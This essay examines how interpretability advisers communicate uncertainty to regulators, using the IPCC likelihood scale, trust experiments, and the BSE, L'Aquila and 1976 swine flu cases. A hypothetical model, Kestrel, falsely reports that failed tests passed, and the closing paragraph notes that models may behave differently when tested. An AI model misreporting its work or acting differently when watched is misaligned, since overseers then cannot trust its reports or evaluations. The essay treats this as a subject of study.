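An official can misunderstand how strong the evidence is even when her adviser knows. Suppose a researcher writes that a model is "unlikely" to hide a dangerous behaviour. He means about 5%, but the official takes him to mean 30%. If she thinks releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as a needless delay, she will release the model only if she puts the probability below 10%. She therefore holds back a model she would have released if he had given her the number.

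### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC has had to coordinate hundreds of authors who might each use "likely" differently. In 2010 Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote guidance that asked them to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability that something has happened or will happen. Confidence is a judgement about how well the evidence supports a finding, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the different lines of evidence agree. It has five levels, from very low to very high.

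Each likelihood term has a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---:|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". When the evidence can't support a probability, authors can report only their confidence.

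The two scales matter for interpretability because the same probability can rest on very different evidence. One team might put the chance of a hidden behaviour at 5% after months of tests with several methods, while another might give the same figure after an afternoon with one probe. A regulator could reasonably release the model in the first case and pay for more tests in the second, but only if her advisers had told her what evidence the estimate was based on.

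### What readers make of the words

In a 2009 study in Psychological Science, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave 223 people 13 sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the term in each one conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, lower for "very likely" and higher for "very unlikely". Even people who could consult the IPCC's table often gave figures outside the official range. Readers did better when the sentence included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

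In 2014 Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson published a much larger version in Nature Climate Change, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the probability words to mean something closer to 50% than intended, and putting numbers in the text again helped. A number beside the word therefore works better than a definition in an appendix.

An old story from American intelligence suggests that officials make the same mistake. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office at the CIA called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A senior State Department official asked Kent what that meant, and Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged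 from 20% to 80%, so the phrase had hidden a disagreement among the experts as well as misleading the reader.

AI companies use such phrases too. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 uses "very unlikely" and similar terms in its headline claims. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10%, which would be an alarming chance of a catastrophe, but many people would use the same words for one in a million. A regulator who sees the phrase in any safety report should find out what probability the company means before relying on it.

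Numbers can also mislead, because "5%" looks like a measurement even when it is one researcher's hunch. The adviser can deal with this by giving a range and saying where it came from.

### Grading the claim

An adviser has to work out how strong a finding is before she can choose the right words for it. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want interpretability researchers to do this more systematically. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same mechanism in contradictory ways. A third study showed that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. An official who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

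They list common faults and what an auditor should look for in each case. Their checklist includes these:

| Fault | What an auditor should look for |
|---|---|
| The explanation works only on the examples studied | Tests on altered inputs and new data |
| The researchers show only favourable cases | Random or complete samples, including failures |
| The method might find patterns in anything | The same method applied to a random or scrambled model |
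| A probe's correlation passes for a cause | Experiments that change the activations |
| A feature stays silent in some cases it should cover | A count of the cases it missed |
| Steering works only on familiar inputs | Tests on varied benchmarks |

Some faults are harder to spot, such as a finding that depends on the choice of measure. In activation patching, researchers run the model on an altered prompt, replace one activation with its value from the original prompt, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. A large effect suggests that this part of the model contributes to the behaviour. But Lan and colleagues warn that using a different measure, such as the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities, can change which parts look important. Two honest advisers could therefore run the same experiment with different measures and name different causes.

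The proposed grading scheme scores a claim by what it depends on. For instance, the claim "This model deceives users" might depend on a probe, which depends on the labels in its training data and on the assumption that planted deception resembles real deception. A shared system would record these links and give each one a weight. If a later study undermined an assumption, the system would mark every claim that depended on it as doubtful and alert the people who followed those claims. The paper suggests building this with probabilistic soft logic, a technique that connects statements through weighted rules and adjusts the weights to fit the evidence. People would check the proposed scores.

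A scheme that scores claims and sends alerts about changes would suit regulators, who seldom hear when a finding they relied on has weakened. In 2025, it would have sent an alert about 2024 advice that assumed sparse autoencoders recover a model's real features. But the scheme is still a proposal, and the platform it needs has no users yet. The scores could also mislead, because a claim graded at 0.7 looks as if it has a 70% chance of being true, when the figure partly reflects weights that somebody chose.

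The paper warns that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is, and that nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested it in practice. Medicine shows that simpler grading can work. Its GRADE system has reviewers sort evidence into four levels of certainty, from high to very low, and give their reasons. An interpretability adviser could do something similar now by going through the checklist by hand and telling the regulator which items a finding fails.

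### One probe result, written three ways

Kestrel is a hypothetical model that writes software and then reports on its own work. A regulator wants to know whether the reports are honest. Researchers have a probe that caught 95% of deceptive answers they had planted and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They run it on 10,000 of Kestrel's reports, and it flags 130.

The researchers compare all 130 flagged reports with the computer's logs. In 25 cases, Kestrel wrote that its software had passed a test when it had failed. Another 100 reports are accurate, and the logs are too incomplete to verify the last five. The researchers also check 500 unflagged reports, chosen at random, and find no false ones.

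An adviser could oversell this:

> Our lie detector is 95% accurate. It caught Kestrel deceiving its users 130 times. The science shows that this model is not safe to release.

The 95% was measured on planted deception. The regulator can't tell from it alone how many flags are correct, because that also depends on how rare deception is. At least 100 of the 130 flags were false alarms. The logs show that 25 reports were false, but not that Kestrel meant to deceive anyone. The last sentence is what Pielke would call stealth advocacy.

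A more nervous adviser might write this:

> These results are tentative because interpretability is a young field. Some outputs may contain patterns consistent with deception, but other explanations are possible.

Nothing in this statement is false, but the adviser could have written it before running the experiment. It gives the regulator no reason to choose one action over another, but it protects the adviser, since no later discovery could prove it wrong.

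A useful version takes more work:

> Kestrel 2.3 sometimes says that its software passed a test when it failed. We don't know whether it does so deliberately. In November 2026 we checked its reports on 10,000 coding tasks, using a probe and the computer's logs. At least 25 reports were false. We found no others in a random sample of 500 that the probe had not flagged, so the total is probably below 90. We have high confidence in these figures for tasks of this kind, but we did not test other uses of the model. Kestrel may have misread the logs, and the probe may respond to failed tests in general rather than to deception. We think deliberate deception is somewhat more likely than not (50–70%), but our confidence is low because this range is our own judgement and we have not yet done a causal experiment. We would lower the estimate if the probe reacted just as strongly when Kestrel admitted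 a failure. We would raise it if suppressing the pattern made Kestrel report failures honestly without making it better at reading the logs. This advice is valid until 31 March 2027 or until the company changes the model, whichever comes first.

The upper figure of 90 comes from the random sample. Checking 500 unflagged reports found no false ones, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most about 0.6%, or 59 of the 9,870 unflagged reports. Adding the 25 confirmed cases and the five unresolved ones gives 89, or about 90.

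The expiry date is useful because advice tends to stay on file long after its subject has changed. The next Kestrel may write better reports or conceal its failures more skilfully, and a probe trained on version 2.3 may not work on it. The date is partly arbitrary, but it forces the official to ask for an update, which is easier than noticing unprompted that old advice no longer applies.

This version makes no recommendation. An adviser who wanted to make one could add it at the end and label it as her own. The regulator might not need it, because the confirmed false reports are already a reason to require the company to check Kestrel's claims against the logs, whatever the model intended.

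A regulator may read only the first two sentences of the advice, or repeat only those to a minister, so they have to contain both the result and its main limit. If the adviser puts the limit in the final paragraph, somebody will probably cut it.

### "Though remain highly uncertain"

On 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Their main conclusion, which Self (2026) quotes in full in *Burnham*, for the website Politics.co.uk, begins "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" and says that, on the current course, AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to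 oversee and control them".

"Believe", "highly uncertain" and "could" all weaken the claim, but the prime minister can't tell from them how likely the outcome is. In the IPCC's terms, the sentence expresses low confidence and gives no likelihood. Someone could have signed it whether they put the chance at 5% or 60%.

The directors may have had no sound basis for a number. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, says that nobody knows how far or how fast the automation of AI research will go, and that progress could slow down or speed up. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors could also leave out a probability in such a case. Even so, Burnham would have learned more from a rough range with a warning about its quality. If, hypothetically, the directors had thought the chance was between 20% and 50%, they could have said so and added that the range was a judgement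 based on little data.

The directors were firmer where they had better grounds. The letter says "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI is in a good position to judge the state of the evidence, but a hurried reader could easily mistake this claim for a prediction that the techniques will fail. The directors also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once the acceleration was under way, which gave a reason to act early without overstating what they knew.

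Burnham relayed the main conclusion accurately. According to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he read it to a committee of MPs on 30 November, including the words "highly uncertain". He added that it was not "all doom", but he also said, in his own words, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

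Burnham's press office mentioned the letter's tipping point but left out the hedge attached to it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does say that the world "could be" nearing a moment when AI development involves few or no people. It also announced that Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter, so anyone could read the original wording that afternoon.

The wording changed further in the press. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that AISI believed this "though is not certain". That is a large change, because "not certain" could also describe someone who is 95% sure. The story opens by saying that AI's development "is in danger of speeding beyond human control". Self kept the directors' sentence intact, but under a headline about the tipping point.

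Other headlines varied more. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) stayed close to the letter. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) also kept "could", but replaced the comparison of two speeds with a prediction about AI running by itself. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) dropped "could". So did the account in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), on the German blog ai-monitor, which gave the letter's core message as controls no longer keeping pace. In Denmark, *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) introduced the letter to readers of Jyllands-Posten as ominous.

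In these few articles, reporters kept "could" more often than "highly uncertain", though the sample is too small to show how the press treats uncertainty in general. Grammar may be part of the reason. A writer can cut "though remain highly uncertain", which sits between two commas, and still have a complete sentence, but has to deliberately replace "could" because it is part of the verb. An adviser who wants reporters to keep a caveat should make it part of the main statement, as in "we don't know whether it does so deliberately".

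Despite the letter's hedge, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement through the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. But a cyberattack had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before, and he had spoken to the heads of two AI companies that weekend. It is therefore unclear how much the letter influenced him, or whether a more confident one would have influenced him more.

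### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Advisers often leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter tested whether this happens in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and climate change. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a verbal statement that the true figure might be higher or lower.

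People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little. Verbal statements caused most of the loss, and numerical ranges caused very little, probably because readers can see from a range how wrong the figure might be but have to guess when told only that "there is some uncertainty".

This fits with Budescu's experiments, in which numbers helped readers understand what the experts meant. So an adviser who gives a range will probably be clearer and lose little trust. By the same reasoning, "though remain highly uncertain" is a riskier hedge, because it expresses doubt without giving a range.

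But van der Bles and colleagues mostly studied uncertainty about measured quantities, such as the number of unemployed people. An AI adviser is often uncertain about a possible future event, or about an interpretation, such as whether a model intended to deceive. Readers may find a range less credible when they can't see what anyone could have counted to get it.

The experiments also measured trust just after people had read the text, so they could not measure how trust changes when a confident statement later turns out to be wrong, as British ministers' assurances about BSE did. If hedging lowers trust a little immediately and false confidence lowers it much more later, experiments of this kind will make hedging look worse than it is.

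### Whether advocacy costs trust

John Kotcher, Teresa Myers and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to Pielke's roles in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. One post reported a finding, another described the risks of climate change, and a third set out the pros and cons of different policies, much as an honest broker would. The other three were advocacy, with one calling for action on climate change in general, one for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants, and one for more nuclear power plants.

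His credibility was high and about the same after five of the six posts, and lower after the one in which he recommended nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the posts.

This result is evidence against the view that all advocacy ruins a scientist's reputation, but it doesn't show that advocacy is harmless. With about 206 people per post, a comparison of two posts had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.28 standard deviations, under the usual assumptions. The study could easily have missed smaller losses. Participants also read only one post each, whereas a regulator may deal with the same advocate for years.

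The nuclear result is hard to interpret because the researchers tested only two specific policies. People may have disliked nuclear power, or found it an odd thing for a climate scientist to recommend. Either way, the effect of advocacy seems to depend on what the scientist advocates. A researcher who asks for access to model internals may lose less trust than one who asks for a ban on new models, but nobody has tested this.

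Floyd Jiuyun Zhang found a much larger effect in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19* (2023). In a preregistered experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, Zhang told a randomly chosen group that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Among Donald Trump's supporters, trust in Nature fell sharply, and trust in scientists in general fell by less.

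When Zhang offered participants Nature articles about COVID-19 vaccines, the journal's endorsement of Biden also cut requests from Trump supporters by more than a third. Biden's supporters trusted the journal slightly more, but most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The endorsement did little to change anyone's view of the candidates, so it won few votes.

A journal that endorses a candidate shows the other candidate's supporters that it opposes their side. Recommending a technical test needn't do that, but interpretability researchers face the risk that AI policy may become more partisan. According to ABC News, Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In that climate, an official could take even a narrow request for white-box testing as a sign of which party the researcher supports.

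*Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society across 68 Countries* (2025), by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues, reports a survey of 71,922 people. Their average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 52% agreed that scientists should be more involved in policymaking, and only 23% thought that scientists should not actively advocate for specific policies.

This is good evidence that most people don't object to advocacy in principle, but weaker evidence about how they would react when a scientist advocated something they opposed. Many Trump supporters might have told a survey that scientists should take part in politics and still have turned away from Nature. The question was also about scientists in general, and people may be more suspicious of a researcher who works for an AI company.

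### From the public to officials

None of the four studies of trust was designed to test regulators. The participants were members of the public, most of whom had never heard of the scientist or had no decision to make. An official who reads advice as part of her job can ask the adviser what "unlikely" means, get a second opinion, and remember next year whether the adviser was right. Her trust probably depends much more on the adviser's record than on the wording of one paragraph.

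An official has interests that the participants in trust experiments lacked. If she wants to delay a decision, an admission of uncertainty gives her an excuse. If she has already promised to act, a hedge may annoy her. Experiments that measure trust also can't detect when an official trusts an adviser completely but ignores the advice because following it would cost too much or her minister has ruled it out.

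There is less research on policymakers themselves. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) showed policymakers new results on development programmes and asked them to revise their estimates of how well the programmes worked. The policymakers responded more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. If AI regulators do the same, giving a range will do little harm to an adviser's reputation but may have little effect on the decision. The adviser would then need to explain what each end of the range implies. With Kestrel, she could tell the regulator whether 25 false reports and 90 would call for different safeguards.

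The results on public trust still matter to officials indirectly. A regulator who restricts a popular product has to defend the decision, which is harder if half the public distrusts the scientists behind it. So the effect in Zhang's experiment may reach officials mainly through voters, even if no official personally thinks less of a researcher who takes sides.

Researchers could send officials the same probe result with or without a range, or with or without a recommendation, and ask what they would do. But even if everyone in a unit the size of the EU AI Office's evaluation team took part, in two groups of 18, the experiment would probably detect a difference only if it were nearly a whole standard deviation or more, which is far larger than most effects in this field. Researchers could recruit officials from several countries and from other areas of regulation, but would then have to assume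 that a drug regulator interprets a deception probe's result in much the same way as an AI regulator. For now, most of the evidence about how officials respond to uncertain advice comes from past crises.

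## False reassurance and false alarm: BSE, L'Aquila and swine flu

An adviser can mistakenly tell officials that a danger is small, or persuade them to act against one that never arrives. BSE in Britain and the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy are well-documented cases of false reassurance, while the American swine flu programme of 1976 was a response to a false alarm.

### BSE and the missing caveat

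Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it in November 1986 and came to suspect that the cause was feed containing the remains of other animals. In April 1988 ministers appointed a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on the risks to animals and people. None of its four members specialised in such diseases.

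The working party reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this assessment was wrong. One reason for optimism was that British sheep had carried a related disease, scrapie, for over 200 years without any sign that people could catch it. That was reasonable evidence about scrapie, but nobody knew whether BSE would behave the same way.

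Within a few weeks, statements in Parliament had weakened the caveat. On 16 February, just after ministers received the report, the junior agriculture minister Donald Thompson told the Commons that there was "no evidence" of transmission to humans, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. When the report came out on 27 February, Baroness Trumpington gave the House of Lords a long and mostly fair summary, also in Hansard. She included the warning, but with "serious" in place of "extremely serious", and when she described the risk in her own words, "remote" became "very remote". Anyone who used her wording to estimate the expected harm would have underestimated both its probability and its severity.

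Hansard shows that a Commons answer on 10 March still included the warning, but that Thompson left it out when the Labour MP Ron Davies asked on 4 April about the hazard from cattle incubating BSE without symptoms. His whole reply was that the Southwood report had concluded that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health.

This answer also applied the advice to a question it had barely addressed. The working party had recommended destroying cattle with symptoms and keeping certain organs out of baby food, but it had not recommended keeping the brains and spinal cords of apparently healthy cattle out of food for adults. In 1996 New Scientist quoted Southwood as saying the working party had thought a wider ban was a "no-goer" with the agriculture ministry. If so, the advice that ministers quoted as a scientific judgement was partly a guess about what they would accept.

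The government announced a wider ban in June 1989, and it took effect in England and Wales that November. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that ten people had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease. He said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the ban. By 10 February 2025 the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) had counted 178 British deaths from the variant, 123 of them confirmed and 55 probable.

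That figure measures the harm done by the disease much more clearly than the harm done by the missing caveat. If Dorrell's explanation was right, the first victims caught the disease before the ban, and some may have caught it before anyone had identified BSE. Southwood wrote in *'Too secret...too late'* that we may never know whether lax enforcement after 1989 caused any deaths.

One part of the warning did survive. The working party had wanted doctors to watch for changes in the pattern of CJD, and in 1990 the government set up a surveillance unit in Edinburgh. Its staff would keep checking whether the working party had been wrong, even if ministers left the caveat out of an answer to an MP. The unit identified the new variant in 1996.

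### What the Phillips Inquiry found

A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote, so they concentrated on preventing the public from overreacting. Phillips called this "campaign of reassurance" a mistake, because people felt betrayed when they heard the news in 1996.

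The inquiry found that secrecy had also slowed the science. In the first half of 1987, the agriculture ministry restricted what its vets could tell others about the new disease. More openness would probably have brought in reports of cases sooner and given the ministry a better picture of the outbreak.

Fear of panic also led officials to play down the importance of the 1989 ban when they presented it, and Phillips thought this had made people less rigorous about carrying it out. Slaughterhouse workers, whose care was supposed to keep beef safe, had also heard that it was safe. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat.

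Phillips also criticised officials' use of Southwood's report. For years they cited it as if it had established scientifically that the risk was remote, when it was a provisional opinion based on very little evidence. They had also not examined its reasoning closely enough when they received it. Phillips wanted departments to keep enough in-house expertise to evaluate a committee's advice, committees to publish their reasoning, and governments to be open about uncertainty.

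Other accounts judge officials more harshly than Phillips did. Southwood thought the ministry had been too optimistic and too "soft" on the industry. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, reject policymakers' claim to have been extremely cautious, and argue that policy never took proper account of the available evidence. But even on Phillips's account, honest people presented a guess as a guarantee.

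### The rules Britain wrote afterwards

In 1997 Robert May, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, issued the first guidelines on using scientific advice. Under the 2010 edition, departments should identify early which issues need expert advice and consult widely, particularly when the evidence is uncertain. According to the government's summary, they should also publish the evidence as soon as possible and explain decisions that appear to conflict with it.

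A separate code for advisory committees followed in 2001 (Research Professional News, 2011). The current edition is the UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), which officials last amended in March 2024. They promised an update every five years, so the next is due in 2026.

Several of its provisions address what went wrong with BSE. Committees should state their assumptions, describe the extent of any uncertainty and, where appropriate, say what new information would prompt a review. They should record serious disagreements instead of hiding them behind a consensus. Departments should not make announcements about a committee's advice until its chair and members have cleared them.

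Under the clearance rule, Southwood might have seen Thompson's April answer and put the missing sentence back. But his working party had finished its job by then, and the rule doesn't help much once a committee has dispersed. A department also might not treat a one-sentence reply to an MP as an announcement.

The code is guidance, which the government expects committees to apply "where possible". It covers only committees, so it would not apply when an official phones an interpretability researcher at a university. The broader principles printed with it do cover independent advisers, and commit the government to representing evidence accurately when it explains its decisions. But they exclude civil servants who give scientific advice, including most of the AI Security Institute's staff, because other codes of conduct apply to them. British ministers could therefore get much of their advice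 about model internals without the safeguards that followed BSE.

### L'Aquila and what the courts punished

By early 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian town of L'Aquila for months. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was frightening people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. The Civil Protection Department called its Major Risks Commission to a meeting in the town on 31 March. In a phone call the day before, tapped by police, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. A court acquitted him in a separate trial in 2016.

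The commission usually met in private, but this time local officials attended and some of the scientists spoke to journalists, according to *Verdict Overturned for Italian Geoscientists Convicted of Manslaughter* (2014). The minutes record the seismologist Enzo Boschi saying that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told the public something quite different. He said in a television interview that scientists had assured him there was no danger, because the tremors were discharging energy, and he agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. He recorded the interview before the meeting, so he can't have been summarising what the experts said there.

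The claim about energy was wrong. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so a few tremors make almost no difference to the energy available for a large one. A swarm of tremors is a reason for more concern. An international commission led by the seismologist Thomas Jordan reported in 2011 that the short-term probability of a large earthquake can rise more than a hundredfold but usually stays below 1% a day. A large earthquake was therefore unlikely, but people deciding where to sleep also needed to know that the risk had gone up.

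The earthquake struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, as Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports. In October 2012 a judge convicted him and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

The court found that the scientists had negligently played down the risk of an earthquake. Many people believe that it punished them for failing to predict one. A report for the news agency AFP by Mackinnon (2014) opens with this claim, although its next paragraph gives the court's actual finding. The judge, Marco Billi, stated that the scientists were not guilty of failing to predict the earthquake. According to ZME Science (2015), he called their analysis of the risk "superficial, approximate and generic".

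In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted all six scientists. It upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis, holding him responsible for some of the 29 deaths in the trial, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. Italy's highest court confirmed the outcome on 20 November 2015, according to the national geophysics institute, INGV. The one conviction that stood was for wrongly reassuring the public, not for failing to predict the earthquake or giving a poor scientific estimate.

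The experts also went unpunished for staying silent. During the meeting, the volcanologist Franco Barberi asked his colleagues what they thought of the idea that tremors discharge energy, and none replied. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* describes how the prosecutor, Romolo Como, demanded to know at the appeal why nobody had objected. The defence answered that informing the public was the job of De Bernardinis and the local officials. Como later told Eos that it was "simplistic" to put all the responsibility for communication on the Civil Protection Department.

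I think the appeal court drew the line in the right place for criminal law, but an adviser should hold herself to a higher standard. If an official misstates the science in front of her, she should correct the error, because she may be the only person present who knows it is wrong and a correction takes one sentence. She should not be jailed for keeping quiet, though. The commission's president, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned in protest after the 2012 verdict. If advisers could go to prison for reassuring people but not for alarming them, many would refuse to advise and the rest would warn about every risk.

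### How a possibility became a vaccination programme

In February 1976 a 19-year-old army recruit died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and tests showed that he and several others had swine flu. The virus seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Later tests suggested that several hundred recruits had caught it, but no one else died, and nobody found it spreading outside the fort.

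Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed what happened next in *The Swine Flu Affair*, written for the US health department. The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Their private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%, but nobody asked for them. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, then wrote a memo recommending vaccination for almost everyone in the country. It described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, a phrase that could mean almost any of those numbers or a much higher one.

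Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, passed the message to the White House budget office. He wrote that there was evidence that a major epidemic would come that autumn and that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". No scientist had predicted this, but a possibility had become a forecast after passing through two offices.

On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of prominent scientists, asked for a show of hands, and saw no opposition. That day he announced that he wanted to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". By summer nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and supported the programme in March, wanted to store the vaccine rather than give it to people, but the plan didn't change.

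The programme began vaccinating people on 1 October and reached more than 40 million. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among those vaccinated. Later studies put the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 vaccinations. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release the remaining flu vaccine. He describes this dilemma in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's report.

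Neustadt and Fineberg blamed overconfidence in theories based on thin evidence, and experts' eagerness to make politicians do the right thing. They also thought the government had decided more than it needed to in March. It had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, because production took months, but it could have waited to decide whether to inject it. Sencer and his colleagues treated these as one decision, which left them no natural point to reconsider.

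One adviser, the public health professor Russell Alexander, had seen the problem. At the March meeting he suggested that the government might stockpile the vaccine until a pandemic was clearly under way, and he asked what new information would make the group change its mind about vaccinating everyone. He spoke quietly and did not insist, and some of his colleagues barely remembered what he said. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and Ernest May recommended "Alexander's question" to anyone making a decision under uncertainty. Under Britain's code, committees should now answer much the same question by indicating what would prompt a review.

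In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their 1978 report, Neustadt and Fineberg take up a similar recommendation from the government's auditors, who had told Congress that the department should decide in advance when to re-evaluate a programme based on very limited data.

### Which mistake to fear more

David Sencer and Donald Millar, who had both worked on the programme, defended it in 2006. They wrote that when lives are at stake, it is "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction".

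A rough calculation partly supports them. Suppose there was only a 2% chance of a pandemic as bad as the one in 1918, and that it would have killed 500,000 Americans. The expected toll would then have been 10,000 deaths. Vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, if one patient in 20 died, 100 deaths. If the vaccine had prevented a tenth of the expected pandemic deaths, it would have saved 1,000 lives on average.

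But 2% was the low estimate for any swine flu pandemic, and Fort Dix gave little reason to expect one as deadly as 1918. The calculation also compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. Alexander had suggested stockpiling the vaccine, which could have prevented many of the same deaths in a pandemic, and nobody would have been injected if the virus never appeared. Sencer's best reply was that flu might spread across the country faster than health workers could vaccinate people. Nobody could be sure about that in March, but after several months without any spread, waiting should have looked much safer.

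So a false alarm can be a reasonable judgement that turns out to be wrong, and so can false reassurance. Southwood's estimate may have been a fair reading of the evidence in 1989. But advice, or a decision based on it, is hard to defend if it makes no provision for being wrong.

I still fear false reassurance more than false alarm when the possible harm is very large and slow to appear. Americans knew by the winter of 1976 that the swine flu alarm had been false, but it took the British seven years to learn that Southwood's reassurance about BSE was wrong. By then some of the people who gave it had left their jobs, and nobody could undo the exposure. An adviser who worries about embarrassment therefore has a reason to lean towards reassurance, at least when the danger develops slowly.

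Fearing one mistake more than another can justify acting at a lower probability, but it doesn't justify overstating the probability. Mathews could have written that experts put the chance of a pandemic at 2–20% and that a bad one might kill hundreds of thousands of people. That would have been alarming enough, and Ford's staff would have had a probability to revise when the virus failed to spread.

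### "Our probe found no sign of deception"

In the BSE and swine flu cases, experts reached a conclusion that depended on conditions, and those conditions were lost as the conclusion was passed to people with more power and less time. L'Aquila fits this pattern less well because De Bernardinis spoke first, and the experts lent their authority to a message that officials had already chosen.

A finding about a model's internals could lose its conditions just as easily. In this hypothetical chain, nobody sets out to mislead anyone:

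| Writer | Wording | What the writer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | "The probe flagged 104 of 10,000 coding transcripts. We read those 104 and found no deception. The probe catches 95% of the deception we planted, but we don't know how much it catches of any other kind." | |
| Company's system card | "Our probe found no sign of deception in 10,000 coding transcripts." | The untested kinds of deception, and the fact that people read only 104 transcripts |
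| Regulator's briefing | "White-box tests found no deception." | The type of task and the number of transcripts |
| Minister | "Experts have looked inside this model, and it does not deceive people." | The difference between finding no deception and there being none |

The system card and the briefing are each shorter than the version before, and both are still more or less true. Only the minister's sentence is plainly unsupported, though a reader who saw only the briefing might think it a fair paraphrase.

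The situation could get worse if an MP then asks about a newer version of the model, which works for days at a time as an agent, and the minister's office replies with the same sentence. No one has run the probe on that version or on that kind of work. Thompson similarly answered a question about cattle without symptoms by quoting a general conclusion about BSE.

A researcher can make this less likely by putting the main condition in the same clause as the result and by asking to see any public statement that relies on her work. She can also propose a task that somebody has to carry out, as Southwood's working party did with CJD. For example, she might recommend that the company repeat the test on every new version and report any confirmed case of deception in real use to the regulator within a week. Officials may then ask about a late report even if they have forgotten the caveat.

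She should also separate decisions that needn't be made together, as Alexander wanted to. If a probe gives a worrying but unclear result, a regulator could immediately require the company to preserve its logs and give outside testers access, then decide whether to block the model once the testers report back. This only works if the company delays the release or can withdraw the model later, which is impossible once it has published the weights.

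### Where the comparisons fail

Unlike earthquakes, viruses or cattle with BSE, an AI model may change its behaviour when it recognises that it is being tested. "No sign of deception" is therefore weaker evidence than "no sign of scrapie in people", which was at least based on two centuries in which sheep farmers and butchers had no reason to hide anything.

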